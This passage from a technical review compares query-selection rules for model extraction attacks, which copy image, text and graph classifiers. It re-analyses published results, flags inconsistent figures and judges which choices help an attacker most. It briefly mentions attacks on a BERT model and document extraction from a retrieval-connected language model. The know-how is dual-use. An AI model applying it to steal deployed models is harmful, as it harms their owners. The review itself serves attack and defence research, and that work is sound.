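Ducoffe and Precioso tested their method on three image tasks: MNIST digits, photographs of shoes and handbags (Shoe-Bag), and doodles of cats, faces, angels and dolphins (Quick-Draw). For each task they trained two networks, the small LeNet5 and the larger VGG8, and averaged the results over five runs. The core-set baseline is the full k-center method, including the integer program. The table shows accuracy on the true labels because these experiments had no victim model.

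| Task and network | DeepFool, 100 labels (%) | Random, 100 labels (%) | DeepFool, 1,000 labels (%) | Core-set, 1,000 labels (%) | Entropy, 1,000 labels (%) | Random, 1,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 82.77 | 77.56 | 98.02 | 98.03 | 96.41 | 95.31 |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 84.28 | 69.79 | 98.59 | 97.88 | 94.60 | 94.46 |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 94.62 | 95.50 | 99.10 | 99.25 | 98.98 | 98.07 |
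| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 87.73 | 86.78 | 99.50 | 99.12 | 83.75 | 97.08 |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 82.56 | 78.09 | 91.09 | 90.53 | 89.09 | 89.42 |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 84.23 | 78.28 | 93.91 | 92.62 | 91.03 | 89.94 |

With 1,000 labels, the DeepFool method beat random selection by 1 to 4 percentage points. It was slightly behind the core-set method in two cases and ahead by up to 1.3 points in the other four. With 100 labels, it was 0.9 points worse than random selection on Shoe-Bag with LeNet5, although Ducoffe and Precioso claim that it is always better.

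Some of the baseline figures look unreliable. The entropy rule's accuracy on Shoe-Bag with VGG8 is 83.75% at 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, and random selection with LeNet5 stays at 98.07% from 500 to 1,000 labels. Averages over five runs should vary at least slightly as the training set grows. Training may have failed in some runs, or the table may contain errors, so the 16-point lead over the entropy rule on Shoe-Bag means little.

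### How much comes from the perturbed copies?

The DeepFool method trained on about twice as many images as random selection for the same number of labels. Ducoffe and Precioso did not test it without the perturbed copies, or add such copies to randomly chosen images, so their results can't separate the benefit of choosing images near the boundary from the benefit of the extra training data.

The copies could well account for some of the gain. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training four networks for five more passes over DeepFool examples, without selecting any images. The error rate of a small CIFAR-10 network fell from 22.6% to 20.0%, and those of the other three fell by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The size of the perturbation mattered, since examples from a cruder attack, which makes larger changes, raised the CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 28.6%.

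Ducoffe and Precioso also counted how many labels each method needed to come within half a point of the accuracy of a network trained on the whole dataset.

| Task and network | DeepFool: labels | DeepFool: training images | Core-set: labels and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 1,210 | 2,410 | 1,810 |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 980 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 1,070 | 2,130 | 860 |
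| Shoe-Bag, VGG8 | 530 | 1,050 | 400 |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 7,470 | 14,930 | at least 8,590 |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 4,810 | 9,610 | at least 6,750 |

The DeepFool method needed fewer labels than the core-set method on MNIST and Quick-Draw, but more on Shoe-Bag. The core-set method needed fewer training images on MNIST and Shoe-Bag. Its Quick-Draw figures are only lower bounds, so that comparison is inconclusive. An attacker pays for labels, not training images, so the label count is the relevant one if the copies are useful. For an attacker who discards the copies, as Pal and colleagues do, these experiments probably overstate DeepFool's gain.

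### Computing cost

DeepFool selection takes far more computation than the entropy or gap rule. Those rules run each pool input through the substitute model once, while DeepFool computes a gradient for every class at every iteration. With 43 traffic-sign classes, two iterations take 86 gradient computations per input.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool's running time on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. It took 220 milliseconds per image for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.1 seconds for a larger one. At those speeds, the almost 960,000 evaluations in the earlier example of a ten-round extraction attack would take about 59 hours with the small network and 12 days with the larger one. Modern hardware is much faster, and the attacker can divide the pool among several machines because each input's score doesn't depend on the others.

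The attacker can also save time by scoring only a random 10,000 candidates per round, as Ducoffe and Precioso's method allows. This would cut the 59 hours to about six but leave fewer inputs near the boundary to choose from. CleverHans, a software library for creating adversarial examples, lets the attacker limit the number of classes DeepFool considers and the number of iterations it runs. Considering only the ten most probable of 43 traffic-sign classes would avoid about three-quarters of the gradient computations, but could miss a nearer boundary with a less probable class.

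Ducoffe and Precioso present speed as an advantage of DeepFool over the core-set method. Choosing 10 images from a pool of 800 took 127 seconds with DeepFool and between 785 and 892 seconds with core-set. But the slow part of the core-set method is its integer program, which Pal and colleagues leave out. Sener and Savarese's greedy selection took only 106 seconds in total with 40,000 unlabelled images. At Ducoffe and Precioso's speed of about 0.16 seconds per image, DeepFool would take an hour and three-quarters to score that many. The two teams used different machines, but greedy k-center is clearly faster at this scale.

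### How accurate is the distance?

DeepFool always steps towards the boundary that looks nearest from the current point, so it may not find the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this but believe its perturbations are close to the minimum. On average, they were about a fifth as large as those from a faster one-step attack and slightly smaller than those from a much slower optimisation method.

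*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives a geometric reason for the error. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. Under certain conditions, DeepFool's steps are guaranteed to converge to a point on the boundary, but not to meet it at a right angle. The paper adds a projection step that turns the perturbation towards the correct direction.

The error in DeepFool's distance estimate can be small. For example, the score $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2-1$ has a curved boundary where $f=0$. From $(3, 1)$, two DeepFool steps reach a point almost exactly on the boundary, at about $(2.79, 0.36)$, which is 0.674 from the start. The nearest boundary point, at about $(2.92, 0.34)$, is 0.662 from the start, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by about 2%.

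If the perturbation changes the predicted class, DeepFool can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, because the path to the perturbed input must cross a boundary. DeepFool may therefore overlook an input that is close to the boundary, but an input with a small perturbation must be close. Researchers who need more accurate distances use constrained optimisation, which is much slower. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a modified DeepFool because optimisation would have taken too long for the 550 models it analyses. Selection needs only a good ranking, so overestimating every distance by 2% would do no harm.

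### The substitute's boundary and the victim's

A more serious problem is that DeepFool, like the entropy and gap rules, relies on the substitute's decision boundary, which may be far from the victim's. Measuring the distance to the substitute's boundary exactly would not fix this.

Ducoffe and Precioso provide some evidence that different networks have similar boundaries. They selected 1,000 MNIST images using LeNet5 and trained VGG8 on them. VGG8 reached 97.80% accuracy, compared with 98.59% on images selected using VGG8 itself and 94.46% on random ones. Images selected with one network and used to train another beat random images in five of six tests. In the sixth, LeNet5 scored 0.2 points lower when trained on Quick-Draw images selected with VGG8 than when trained on random ones.

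This is encouraging for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture or who wants to change the substitute's architecture later. However, both networks learned the same task from true labels, whereas a substitute trained on a few hundred ImageNet pictures with traffic-sign labels may have boundaries very different from the victim's. The transfer tests also include no results for DeepFool selection without the perturbed copies.

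The nearest boundary may also lie in a direction in which real photographs don't vary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that barely visible changes, about a thousandth the magnitude of the image, were enough to fool large ImageNet classifiers. With such networks, almost every photograph is close to a boundary in pixel space, including clear pictures that the victim and substitute both classify correctly. A small perturbation is therefore weak evidence that the two models will disagree on natural images.

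### Redundant batches

Like the entropy and gap rules, DeepFool scores each input separately, so it can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Ducoffe and Precioso suspect that correlated queries explain why several other methods sometimes did worse than random selection in their experiments, and they suggest adding a measure of diversity to their own method. Pal and colleagues add diversity by applying greedy k-center to a shortlist of the inputs with the smallest perturbations.

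### Text

DeepFool doesn't apply directly to text because it relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and a word can't be changed slightly. DeepFool could instead alter embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, but the result usually wouldn't correspond to any sentence. Pal and colleagues considered the adaptation non-trivial and left DeepFool out of their text experiments.

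DeepFool's altered embeddings match no real words, but this is less of a problem for query selection than for creating adversarial examples. The attacker needs only the size of the perturbation to select a sentence, and then sends the original. Distances between embeddings would still raise other problems, such as how to compare a short sentence with a long one.

Two active learning papers take related approaches, though neither tests its method on model extraction. *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space* (2020) maps sentences into the representation space of a pre-trained language model and uses adversarial attacks there to find informative ones. The paper reports that this is more efficient than ordinary uncertainty sampling. In *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) look for the small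 change that most alters the model's predicted probabilities, whether or not it changes the predicted class. They use these perturbations to select sentences that are uncertain and varied. Their method matched or beat strong baselines on four datasets, including AG News and IMDB, which Pal and colleagues use for two of their text victims.

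## How much do the rules gain on public data, alone and combined?

ActiveThief, the 2020 attack by Pal and colleagues, is the usual starting point for selection from public data, and later papers still use it as a baseline. It covers the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign (GTSRB) classifiers and three text classifiers, for MR film-review sentences, longer IMDB reviews and AG News stories. The image queries come from the pool of 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and the text queries from 80,000 Wikipedia passages. The main experiments use hard labels and a copy with the victim's architecture. Total budgets run from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000.

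The table gives percentage agreement for the image victims at three of the five budgets. The last column shows results for the DeepFool and k-center rules combined.

| Victim and budget | Random | Entropy | K-center | DeepFool | DeepFool, then k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.75 | 95.40 |
| MNIST, 20,000 | 95.90 | 96.77 | 96.47 | 96.84 | 97.65 |
| MNIST, 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 97.80 | 98.18 |
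| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.49 | 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 | 71.38 | 72.99 | 72.97 | 71.52 | 73.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 77.00 | 78.36 |
| GTSRB, 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 72.71 | 70.79 |
| GTSRB, 20,000 | 79.49 | 80.07 | 83.59 | 83.43 | 84.29 |
| GTSRB, 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 83.98 | 86.71 |

Most differences between columns are small compared with those between budgets. The gains below are each rule's average lead over random selection across all five budgets, in percentage points.

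| Victim | Entropy | K-center | DeepFool | DeepFool, then k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GTSRB | −0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| All 15 image settings | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| MR | 1.7 | 2.1 | – | – |
| IMDB | 2.5 | 3.3 | – | – |
| AG News | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | – |
| All 15 text settings | 1.9 | 2.1 | – | – |

We can also measure these gains by how many random queries would produce the same agreement. On traffic signs, k-center reached 83.59% with 20,000 queries. Random selection would need about 29,000, based on linear interpolation between its results at 25,000 and 30,000. The same calculation gives about 22,000 for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. At a budget of 20,000, k-center therefore saved the attacker roughly a third of the queries on traffic signs and a tenth on the other two. A saving of a third is useful, but far smaller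 than the exponential savings that theory allows for simple classifiers.

The entropy rule did much better on text than on images. Pal and colleagues did not test the gap rule, but it would have produced the same ranking as entropy on MR and IMDB, which have only two classes, positive and negative. Those two rows are therefore the paper's only evidence about the gap rule.

They also claim that 30% of the pool is enough for agreement "comparable" to using all of it. That is true of the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the best agreement with 30,000 queries was 78.36%, against 84.99% for the whole pool, and on traffic signs it was 86.71% against 93.68%.

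### DeepFool followed by k-center

Pal and colleagues combined the two rules so that DeepFool would select informative queries and k-center would remove near-duplicates. DeepFool shortlists as many pictures as the total query budget allows, and greedy k-center then chooses the batch from that shortlist. With a budget of 10,000, DeepFool shortlists 10,000 pictures and k-center chooses a batch of 700.

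Because k-center here measures distance between probability vectors, the second stage tends to spread the batch over different pairs of classes. Suppose the substitute splits its probability evenly between frog and deer for two pictures, and between ship and truck for a third. The first two have a squared distance of about 0, so k-center is unlikely to select both, while the third is at a squared distance of 1 from either. A batch chosen by DeepFool alone could easily concentrate on a few of the 45 possible pairs among ten classes, or of the 903 among 43 traffic signs.

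At 10,000 queries the shortlist holds about a tenth of the pool, and at 30,000 nearly a third. The DeepFool stage therefore rejects fewer pictures as the budget grows, and the combined rule moves closer to plain k-center. At 10,000 queries the combined rule did worse than both k-center and DeepFool on all three image victims. The shortlist may have been too narrow, or DeepFool distances from such an early substitute may have been a poor filter.

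Pal and colleagues count the combined rule as the winner because it has the highest agreement in 8 of the 15 image settings, while k-center wins 5 and DeepFool 2. But the combined rule and k-center have the same average gain, 1.8 points. The combined rule beats k-center in 8 settings and loses in 7, and its losses add up to slightly more than its wins. The largest difference is a loss of 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 10,000 queries, which a count of wins weights the same as a win of 0.1 points at 30,000. For an attacker, k-center alone is a better choice than the combined rule because it gains as much on average and doesn't need DeepFool's gradient computations.

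### How reliable are the ActiveThief figures?

Each figure is a single number without error bars, and chance seems to move the figures by several points. Random selection on IMDB scored 78.79% with 15,000 queries but 74.70% with 20,000, and extra queries should not make a copy four points worse. The entropy rule's apparent gain of 7 points at 20,000 queries is measured against that one low score.

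The paper also appears to repeat one experiment by accident. Two of its tables report agreement between the default network and a copy of the same design trained on the entire pool. The tables give 84.99% and 81.57% for CIFAR-10, and 93.68% and 91.42% for traffic signs, but they match exactly for all three text victims. Some setting may have changed between the two sets of image experiments. If not, retraining alone can shift agreement by more than any rule's average gain on CIFAR-10.

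Pal and colleagues retrained the substitute after every batch for each selection rule, but trained the random baseline only once, on the whole budget. This shouldn't favour the rules by itself, because every retraining starts from scratch and the last one uses as many labels as the baseline does. But all four rules are compared with the same single random run, so an unlucky run would make them all look good. On MNIST, every rule gained between 3.0 and 4.2 points over a baseline of 91.64% at 10,000 queries, but k-center's average gain at the four larger budgets was only 0.5 points.

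Some of the gains are still too consistent to be luck. K-center beat random selection in 14 of the 15 image settings, and on traffic signs it led by at least 2 points at every budget. DeepFool and the combined rule each beat random selection in 13 settings. Entropy did so in 9, close to the 7 or 8 expected by chance. The settings share victims and a pool, so they are not independent, and these counts somewhat overstate the certainty. They support a small benefit from k-center and DeepFool on image victims and no clear benefit from entropy. They do not show whether k-center is better than the combined rule.

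The text results are noisier still. The MR test set has only 1,000 sentences, according to *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* by Pal, Gupta and colleagues. At around 80% agreement, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, not counting variation in training.

### Soft labels and architecture matter more

At a budget of 10,000 queries, soft labels (class probabilities) raised agreement on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, to 77.29%, while the best selection rule added 0.45 points over random selection. The soft-label result was slightly higher than that of 30,000 random queries with hard labels (only the predicted class). On traffic signs, 10,000 soft labels gave 86.90%, just above the best result that any rule achieved with 30,000 hard labels. For an attacker who can choose the service, whether it returns probabilities matters far more than how the pool is ranked.

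Pal and colleagues report soft-label results only for whichever rule did best with hard labels, and without a random baseline, so it's unclear whether selection helps more or less with soft labels than with hard ones. It could well help less, because a soft label is informative even for an input far from any decision boundary.

The substitute's architecture can also matter more than the selection rule. With the full pool as queries, a traffic-sign victim with two convolution blocks agreed with a two-block copy on 95.02% of test images, but with a four-block copy on only 86.88%. On MNIST, similar mismatches lowered agreement by about one or two points, and for text, replacing one type of network with another changed agreement by at most 4.3 points. Pal and colleagues call this "relatively robust", which is fair for the digits and text but too favorable for the traffic signs.

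An attacker may also want the copy for reconnaissance, to make adversarial examples that fool the victim. No selection rule consistently increased how often these examples worked. On MNIST, the success rate was 49.77% with random queries, 59.55% with DeepFool selection and 47.75% with k-center. On CIFAR-10, random selection had the highest rate, 85.76%, and on traffic signs all the methods were within half a percentage point of each other. All of them, including random selection, did better than an older attack that starts from a few in-distribution images and perturbs them.

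### Scoring with several substitutes

A single substitute can be uncertain for reasons specific to its design. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by training five substitutes with different architectures on the same labels and using them together to score the pool. The five, all pretrained on ImageNet, are ResNet-34, AlexNet, MobileNetV3, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2.

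They tested two scores. Consensus entropy averages the five substitutes' probability vectors and takes the entropy of the average. Label disagreement counts how many substitutes vote for each class and takes the entropy of the vote shares.

Suppose all five substitutes give a picture a probability of 0.6 for frog and 0.4 for deer. The average is the same, so the consensus entropy is 0.67 nats, but the label disagreement is zero because every substitute's top label is frog. Now suppose three substitutes give frog a probability of 1 and the other two give deer a probability of 1. The average and the consensus entropy are unchanged, but the label disagreement is now also 0.67 nats. Label disagreement is a practical but coarse version of query by committee. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so a pool of over a million pictures will contain a great many ties.

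The victims were ResNet-34 classifiers that returned hard labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects in 256 categories) and CUBS-200 (200 species of bird). The pool was the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million pictures. The budget was 30,000 queries, with 3,000 used for validation and the rest split into ten equal batches, the first chosen at random. The table shows percentage agreement. The entropy and k-center columns give Jindal and colleagues' figures for ActiveThief with a single substitute, and the final column gives the best result for the ensemble's ResNet-34 member alone.

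| Victim's task | Random | Entropy | K-center | Ensemble, consensus entropy | Ensemble, label disagreement | ResNet-34 member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88 | 75.26 | 75.71 | 82.97 | 83.82 | 75.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78 | 40.80 | 42.77 | 49.90 | 47.95 | 44.36 |
| Caltech-256 | 61.17 | 56.28 | 61.19 | 64.92 | 66.10 | 61.93 |
| CUBS-200 | 36.90 | 32.05 | 37.68 | 41.68 | 36.46 | 39.16 |

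Among the older rules, entropy selection was worse than random on all four victims, by 3.3 points on average, and k-center made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, k-center was 1.2 points behind random here, although it had been 1.4 points ahead in the original ActiveThief experiment with 30,000 queries.

One possible explanation is the size of the pool. With this budget, ActiveThief picks about 2,100 pictures a round from 100,000, or roughly the top 2%. Jindal and colleagues pick 2,700 from 1.2 million, or roughly the top 0.2%. A more selective rule picks more extreme cases, and the highest-entropy pictures in a public pool are likely to resemble none of the victim's classes. This is a guess, because the two papers also use different substitute networks.

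The ensemble beat random selection by 4 to 7 points in seven of the eight comparisons and did slightly worse in the eighth. Much of that lead probably has little to do with selection, because the ensemble's answer is a majority vote of five networks, some of them stronger than the single ResNet-34 used for the baselines. The ensemble's ResNet-34 member alone beat random selection by only 0.8 points on average, and did worse than random on CIFAR-10. A fair test would also train the five-network ensemble on random queries, but the published comparison doesn't include this.

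The ensemble's members all train on the same labels, but their agreement with the victim depends heavily on the network. Their best agreement on CIFAR-10 ranged from 64.31% for AlexNet to 87.12% for EfficientNet-B2, which beat the whole ensemble. However, only 54.81% of the adversarial examples made on EfficientNet-B2 fooled the victim, compared with 97.64% of those made on the ResNet-34 member. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet-B2 had learned the task well without learning the victim's decision boundaries.

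After the query budget runs out, the attack can continue training on the remaining pictures, using labels from its own ensemble. It keeps only the pictures on which the ensemble's members agree with high confidence, even after a change such as a horizontal flip. This gained as much as 2 points on the two CIFAR victims but lost about 2 on Caltech-256, where most of the confident pictures came from a few classes.

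K-center worked better combined with another method than alone. Adding it to the consensus version of this pipeline raised agreement by 8 points on the birds and 7 on Caltech-256, but lowered it by about 1 point on each CIFAR victim. In the same table, adding k-center to Black-Box Dissector, an earlier hard-label attack, raised agreement by 9 points on the birds and 3 on Caltech-256, but lowered it by 1 to 2 on the others. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the bird classes are so alike that telling them apart takes more varied queries. That doesn't explain the gain on Caltech-256, whose categories are quite distinct.

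### Chaining several criteria

Marich, the attack by Karmakar and Basu, uses one substitute and applies the filters described earlier in sequence. It selects inputs with high entropy, then narrows them to a varied subset, then keeps those closest to past queries on which the substitute disagreed most with the victim. If the first filter passes 1,000 inputs and each later one keeps half, the attacker sends 250 queries a round.

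The attack orders the filters by computing time, running the fastest on the whole pool and the slower ones on what remains. The entropy filter took 1.8 seconds to choose 100 inputs from 4,500, the second filter 10.6 and the third 41.6.

Karmakar and Basu derive the method from an objective that rewards high entropy in the substitute's predictions and penalises the loss between the substitute and the victim. The first filter follows directly from this objective. The third fits less well, because maximising the objective as written would favour queries on which the two models already agree. The practical reason to query near known errors is that the substitute has most to learn there.

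The Marich experiments are useful beyond evaluating Marich because they include the gap rule and report the spread over repeated runs. The table gives task accuracy (not agreement) in percent, with standard deviations.

| Victim → copy | Pool | Queries | Random | Entropy | Gap | K-center | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: logistic regression → same | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9 ± 5.7 | 49.4 ± 4.2 | 52.6 ± 3.6 | 47.6 ± 6.3 | 74.0 ± 6.0 |
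| MNIST: logistic regression → same | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 56.3 ± 8.0 | 81.1 ± 0.6 |
| MNIST: small CNN → same | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 82.5 ± 4.9 | 83.9 ± 3.1 | 82.7 ± 4.5 | 84.9 ± 2.4 | 86.8 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet → small CNN | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 40.1 ± 1.9 | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 37.2 ± 3.4 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet → pretrained ResNet18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 69.9 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 70.7 ± 0.1 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |

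(A CNN is a convolutional network, the standard design for images.)

The gap rule beat random selection in every row, but its gains were clear only against logistic regression, a linear model, where they were 6 and 9 points. In the three rows that involve neural networks, it gained less than a point, well within the spread. Entropy followed the same pattern. This is perhaps not surprising, since active learning theory predicts the largest gains for simple linear victims.

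K-center was the least dependable rule. It was 13 points worse than random selection when the attacker sent photographs to a digit classifier. Karmakar and Basu describe measuring distances between activations. These distances have no upper limit, whereas the limit in ActiveThief's version reduces the effect of outliers, and a photograph is a fairly extreme outlier for a digit classifier. This could explain why k-center is among the best rules in one paper and the worst in another.

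Marich had the highest accuracy in all five settings, but its lead depended heavily on the substitute model. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it beat random selection by 15 points when the substitute was a small CNN trained from scratch and by 1 point when the substitute started as a pretrained ResNet18. With random queries, switching from the small CNN to the pretrained ResNet18 raised accuracy by 30 points. An attacker would therefore gain far more from using a pretrained network, which is free and available to nearly everyone, than from using Marich.

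Some of the paper's figures conflict, so they call for caution. Its main text gives Marich 86.83% in the second setting, but its tables give 81.06%. For the CNN victim, one table reports 6,317 queries and another 1,863. Karmakar and Basu also attacked a BERT language model trained on BBC news stories, using 474 queries from AG News. Marich reached 85.5% there, compared with 79.3% for entropy, 72.8% for the gap rule and 70.5% for k-center. The standard deviations for the other three rules were 12 to 16 points, too large to rank them.

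They left out DeepFool and the combined rule, giving the mistaken reason that ActiveThief needs the victim's full probabilities. ActiveThief's main experiments use only hard labels, and its selection rules use the substitute's own probabilities.

### Learning a selection policy

An attacker can try to learn a selection rule during the attack instead of fixing one in advance. One version of Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, does this with reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices according to the rewards they bring. It relies on a public pool with category labels, such as ImageNet, and learns which categories are worth querying. A simpler version queries the pool at random.

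Dziedzic and colleagues ran both the learned, adaptive policy and the random one while testing their proof-of-work defence, and the adaptive policy produced a less accurate copy of every victim. With 9,000 CIFAR-100 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the adaptive copy reached 32.0% accuracy and the random copy 64.0%. On house numbers, with 24,000 ImageNet queries, the accuracies were 43.9% and 92.5%, and on MNIST, with 10,000 queries, they were 89.7% and 98.7%.

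These losses are the largest effects, in either direction, of selection on public data. A policy that favours a few rewarding categories may leave the substitute with no examples of some of the victim's classes, which could plausibly halve its accuracy. But the comparison was a side result in a paper about defence, and the researchers adjusted the attacks to run under common settings, so a better-tuned policy might not fail so badly. Still, the result shows that an attacker takes a risk by replacing random queries with a more elaborate method.

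### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly builds on or reuses the rules and seldom retests them on public image pools. The broadest new experiment is in *Attackers Can Do Better*. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained substitutes under 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 victims, varying the data, architecture, budget and selection method. They adapted their active learning method from ActiveThief. Of the 44 earlier attacks on image classifiers that they list, 8 use active learning to save queries and 6 use reinforcement learning.

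One of the pools used by Oliynyk and colleagues consists of pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator anyone can download, so the attacker needs no real photographs. With 1,000 of these pictures and no selection rule, a small network trained from scratch agreed with the simplest victim on 23.10% of test images, while a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet agreed on 65.86%. Oliynyk and colleagues report that active learning can improve this attack further, but no rule in the experiments on public data produces a gain close to the 43-point difference between these two networks. This fits the result from Marich, where a pretrained copy also made selection look unimportant.

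An attacker who wants to find out which rule works can test copies only on inputs held back from the pool, and the same experiments show that these tests can be misleading. The ResNet-18 copy agreed with the victim on 88.66% of held-back generated pictures, 23 points more than on the victim's own kind of data. Copies trained on 45,000 pictures from CINIC-10, a harder collection of real photographs in the same ten classes, instead scored lower on held-back pictures (76.02%) than on the real test (87.83%). Errors this large could easily hide a difference of a point or two between rules, so the attacker may have to choose a rule without knowing which works best.

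For graph models, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CEGA*, combine entropy with two other criteria. Their victims are graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a web of linked documents using both the features of each node and its connections. The attacker starts with very few random queries and can send only small batches. In each round, the method ranks the unqueried nodes in three ways and queries those with the best combined rank:

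- by PageRank, which scores a node highly if other important nodes link to it
- by the entropy of the substitute's prediction
- by how far the node lies from the groups that past queries already cover.

Wang and colleagues also offer a slower alternative to entropy, which adds random noise to a node's features many times and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. This resembles DeepFool, since inputs near a boundary change class most easily. They report better accuracy and agreement than comparable methods on standard graph datasets. However, the attacker already has the features and links of the graph that the candidate nodes come from, so the setting is much more favourable than sending ImageNet pictures to a traffic-sign classifier.

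Active learning attacks on graph models have also become common enough that *ATOM* (2025) uses them to generate the suspicious query sequences on which it trains a detector.

Surveys still treat ActiveThief as the standard example of query selection. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists it first in a series of attacks that continues with Army of Thieves and Marich and ends with AugSteal. AugSteal, from 2024, adds a filter based on the image regions behind each prediction, then blends images to get more training data. Zhao and colleagues group ActiveThief with attacks that use problem-domain data, although its pools are public. A reader relying on that classification could easily mistake ActiveThief's small gains on ImageNet pictures for evidence about in-distribution pools.

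Entropy and k-center have remained in use. Both are baselines in Army of Thieves and Marich, and entropy is one of the three criteria in CEGA. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses k-center to vary the topics of its questions in a different kind of attack, which extracts private documents from a language model connected to a database rather than copying the model. The gap rule appears only in Marich's comparisons. Neither Army of Thieves nor Marich compares against DeepFool selection, which did well in 2020, so the evidence for its gains on public data still comes from ActiveThief's single runs.

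## Do the rules beat random queries when the pool matches the victim's data?

The selection rules should work better on an in-distribution pool than on public pictures, because an input that confuses the substitute is then more likely to be a hard example of the victim's own task. Dziedzic and colleagues tested in-distribution pools while evaluating their defence. They implemented all four rules but single out only entropy and gap in their written findings.

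### Accuracy curves for four image victims

The victims classify MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and Fashion-MNIST clothing. The attacker's pool came from each dataset's test set, which the victim had not trained on. The researchers set some test images aside to measure the copy's accuracy. In each round of the entropy attack, the attacker sends 1,000 queries and then trains the copy on all the answers so far.

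On the first three datasets, Dziedzic and colleagues found that the gap rule reached higher accuracy with fewer queries than the entropy rule. On Fashion-MNIST, random queries could produce a more accurate copy than the simple selection rules. The results are curves without stated accuracy figures, so they show which method did better but not by how much.

The researchers also trained the random baseline differently. They sent all the random queries at once and trained one copy, but with a rule they trained after every batch. This matters only if the copy keeps its weights between rounds, which is unclear. If it does, at 50 passes a round it has had 450 passes after nine rounds, compared with 50 for the random copy. The extra training would probably favour the rules, which would make the random copy's success on clothing more striking.

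No rule can make a difference at either end of such a curve, because every method starts with the same kind of random seed set and ends after querying the whole pool. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026), which proposes a way to measure gains in active learning, makes the same observation. The CIFAR-10 attacks use up to 9,000 queries, and the test set has only 10,000 images, some of which are reserved for measurement. After 7,000 queries from a pool of 9,000, any two selections must share at least 5,000 images.

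In their main results, Dziedzic and colleagues report a single set of figures for random querying, an attack that picks the lowest-entropy inputs, and an attack that picks the inputs the defence would penalise least, because all three gave the same results once the pool ran out. Before that point, picking the lowest-entropy inputs lowered the copy's accuracy in most cases. So the choice of queries has an effect, but it is easier to do worse than random querying than to do better.

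### Training on images the attacker never queries

A selection rule picks which pool images to query, and the attacker makes no further use of the rest. Semi-supervised learning also trains the copy on those remaining images, without querying the victim on them. Jagielski and colleagues applied one such method, MixMatch, to model extraction. The attacker queries a random part of the pool and then repeats these steps.

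1. Take a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones, and flip or crop them at random, which leaves their class unchanged.
2. For each unlabelled image, average the copy's predictions over several altered versions to get a guessed label.
3. Sharpen the guess, so that the largest probability grows at the expense of the others:

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}, \qquad 0<T<1.$$

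4. Blend random pairs of images, and blend their labels in the same proportions.
5. Train the copy on the blended images and labels.

With $T=0.5$, MixMatch sharpens a guess of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy rule would send an image this uncertain to the victim. MixMatch instead trains the copy towards its own best guess, which uses no query but can reinforce a mistake.

In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, a MixMatch copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 91.7% accuracy with 8,000 random queries, not far below the victim's 95.6%. A copy trained in the ordinary way on 9,000 random queries reached 65.7%. MixMatch also trains on the unqueried images, but that can't explain the whole 26-point difference, because the MixMatch copy was a Wide-ResNet-28, while the other attacks used a network similar to the victim's ResNet-34.

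Jagielski and colleagues' comparison is cleaner. They attacked a Wide-ResNet-28 and averaged five runs of each kind of training. The table shows task accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, alongside Dziedzic and colleagues' MixMatch results.

| Random queries | Ordinary training (Jagielski and colleagues) | MixMatch (Jagielski and colleagues) | MixMatch (Dziedzic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
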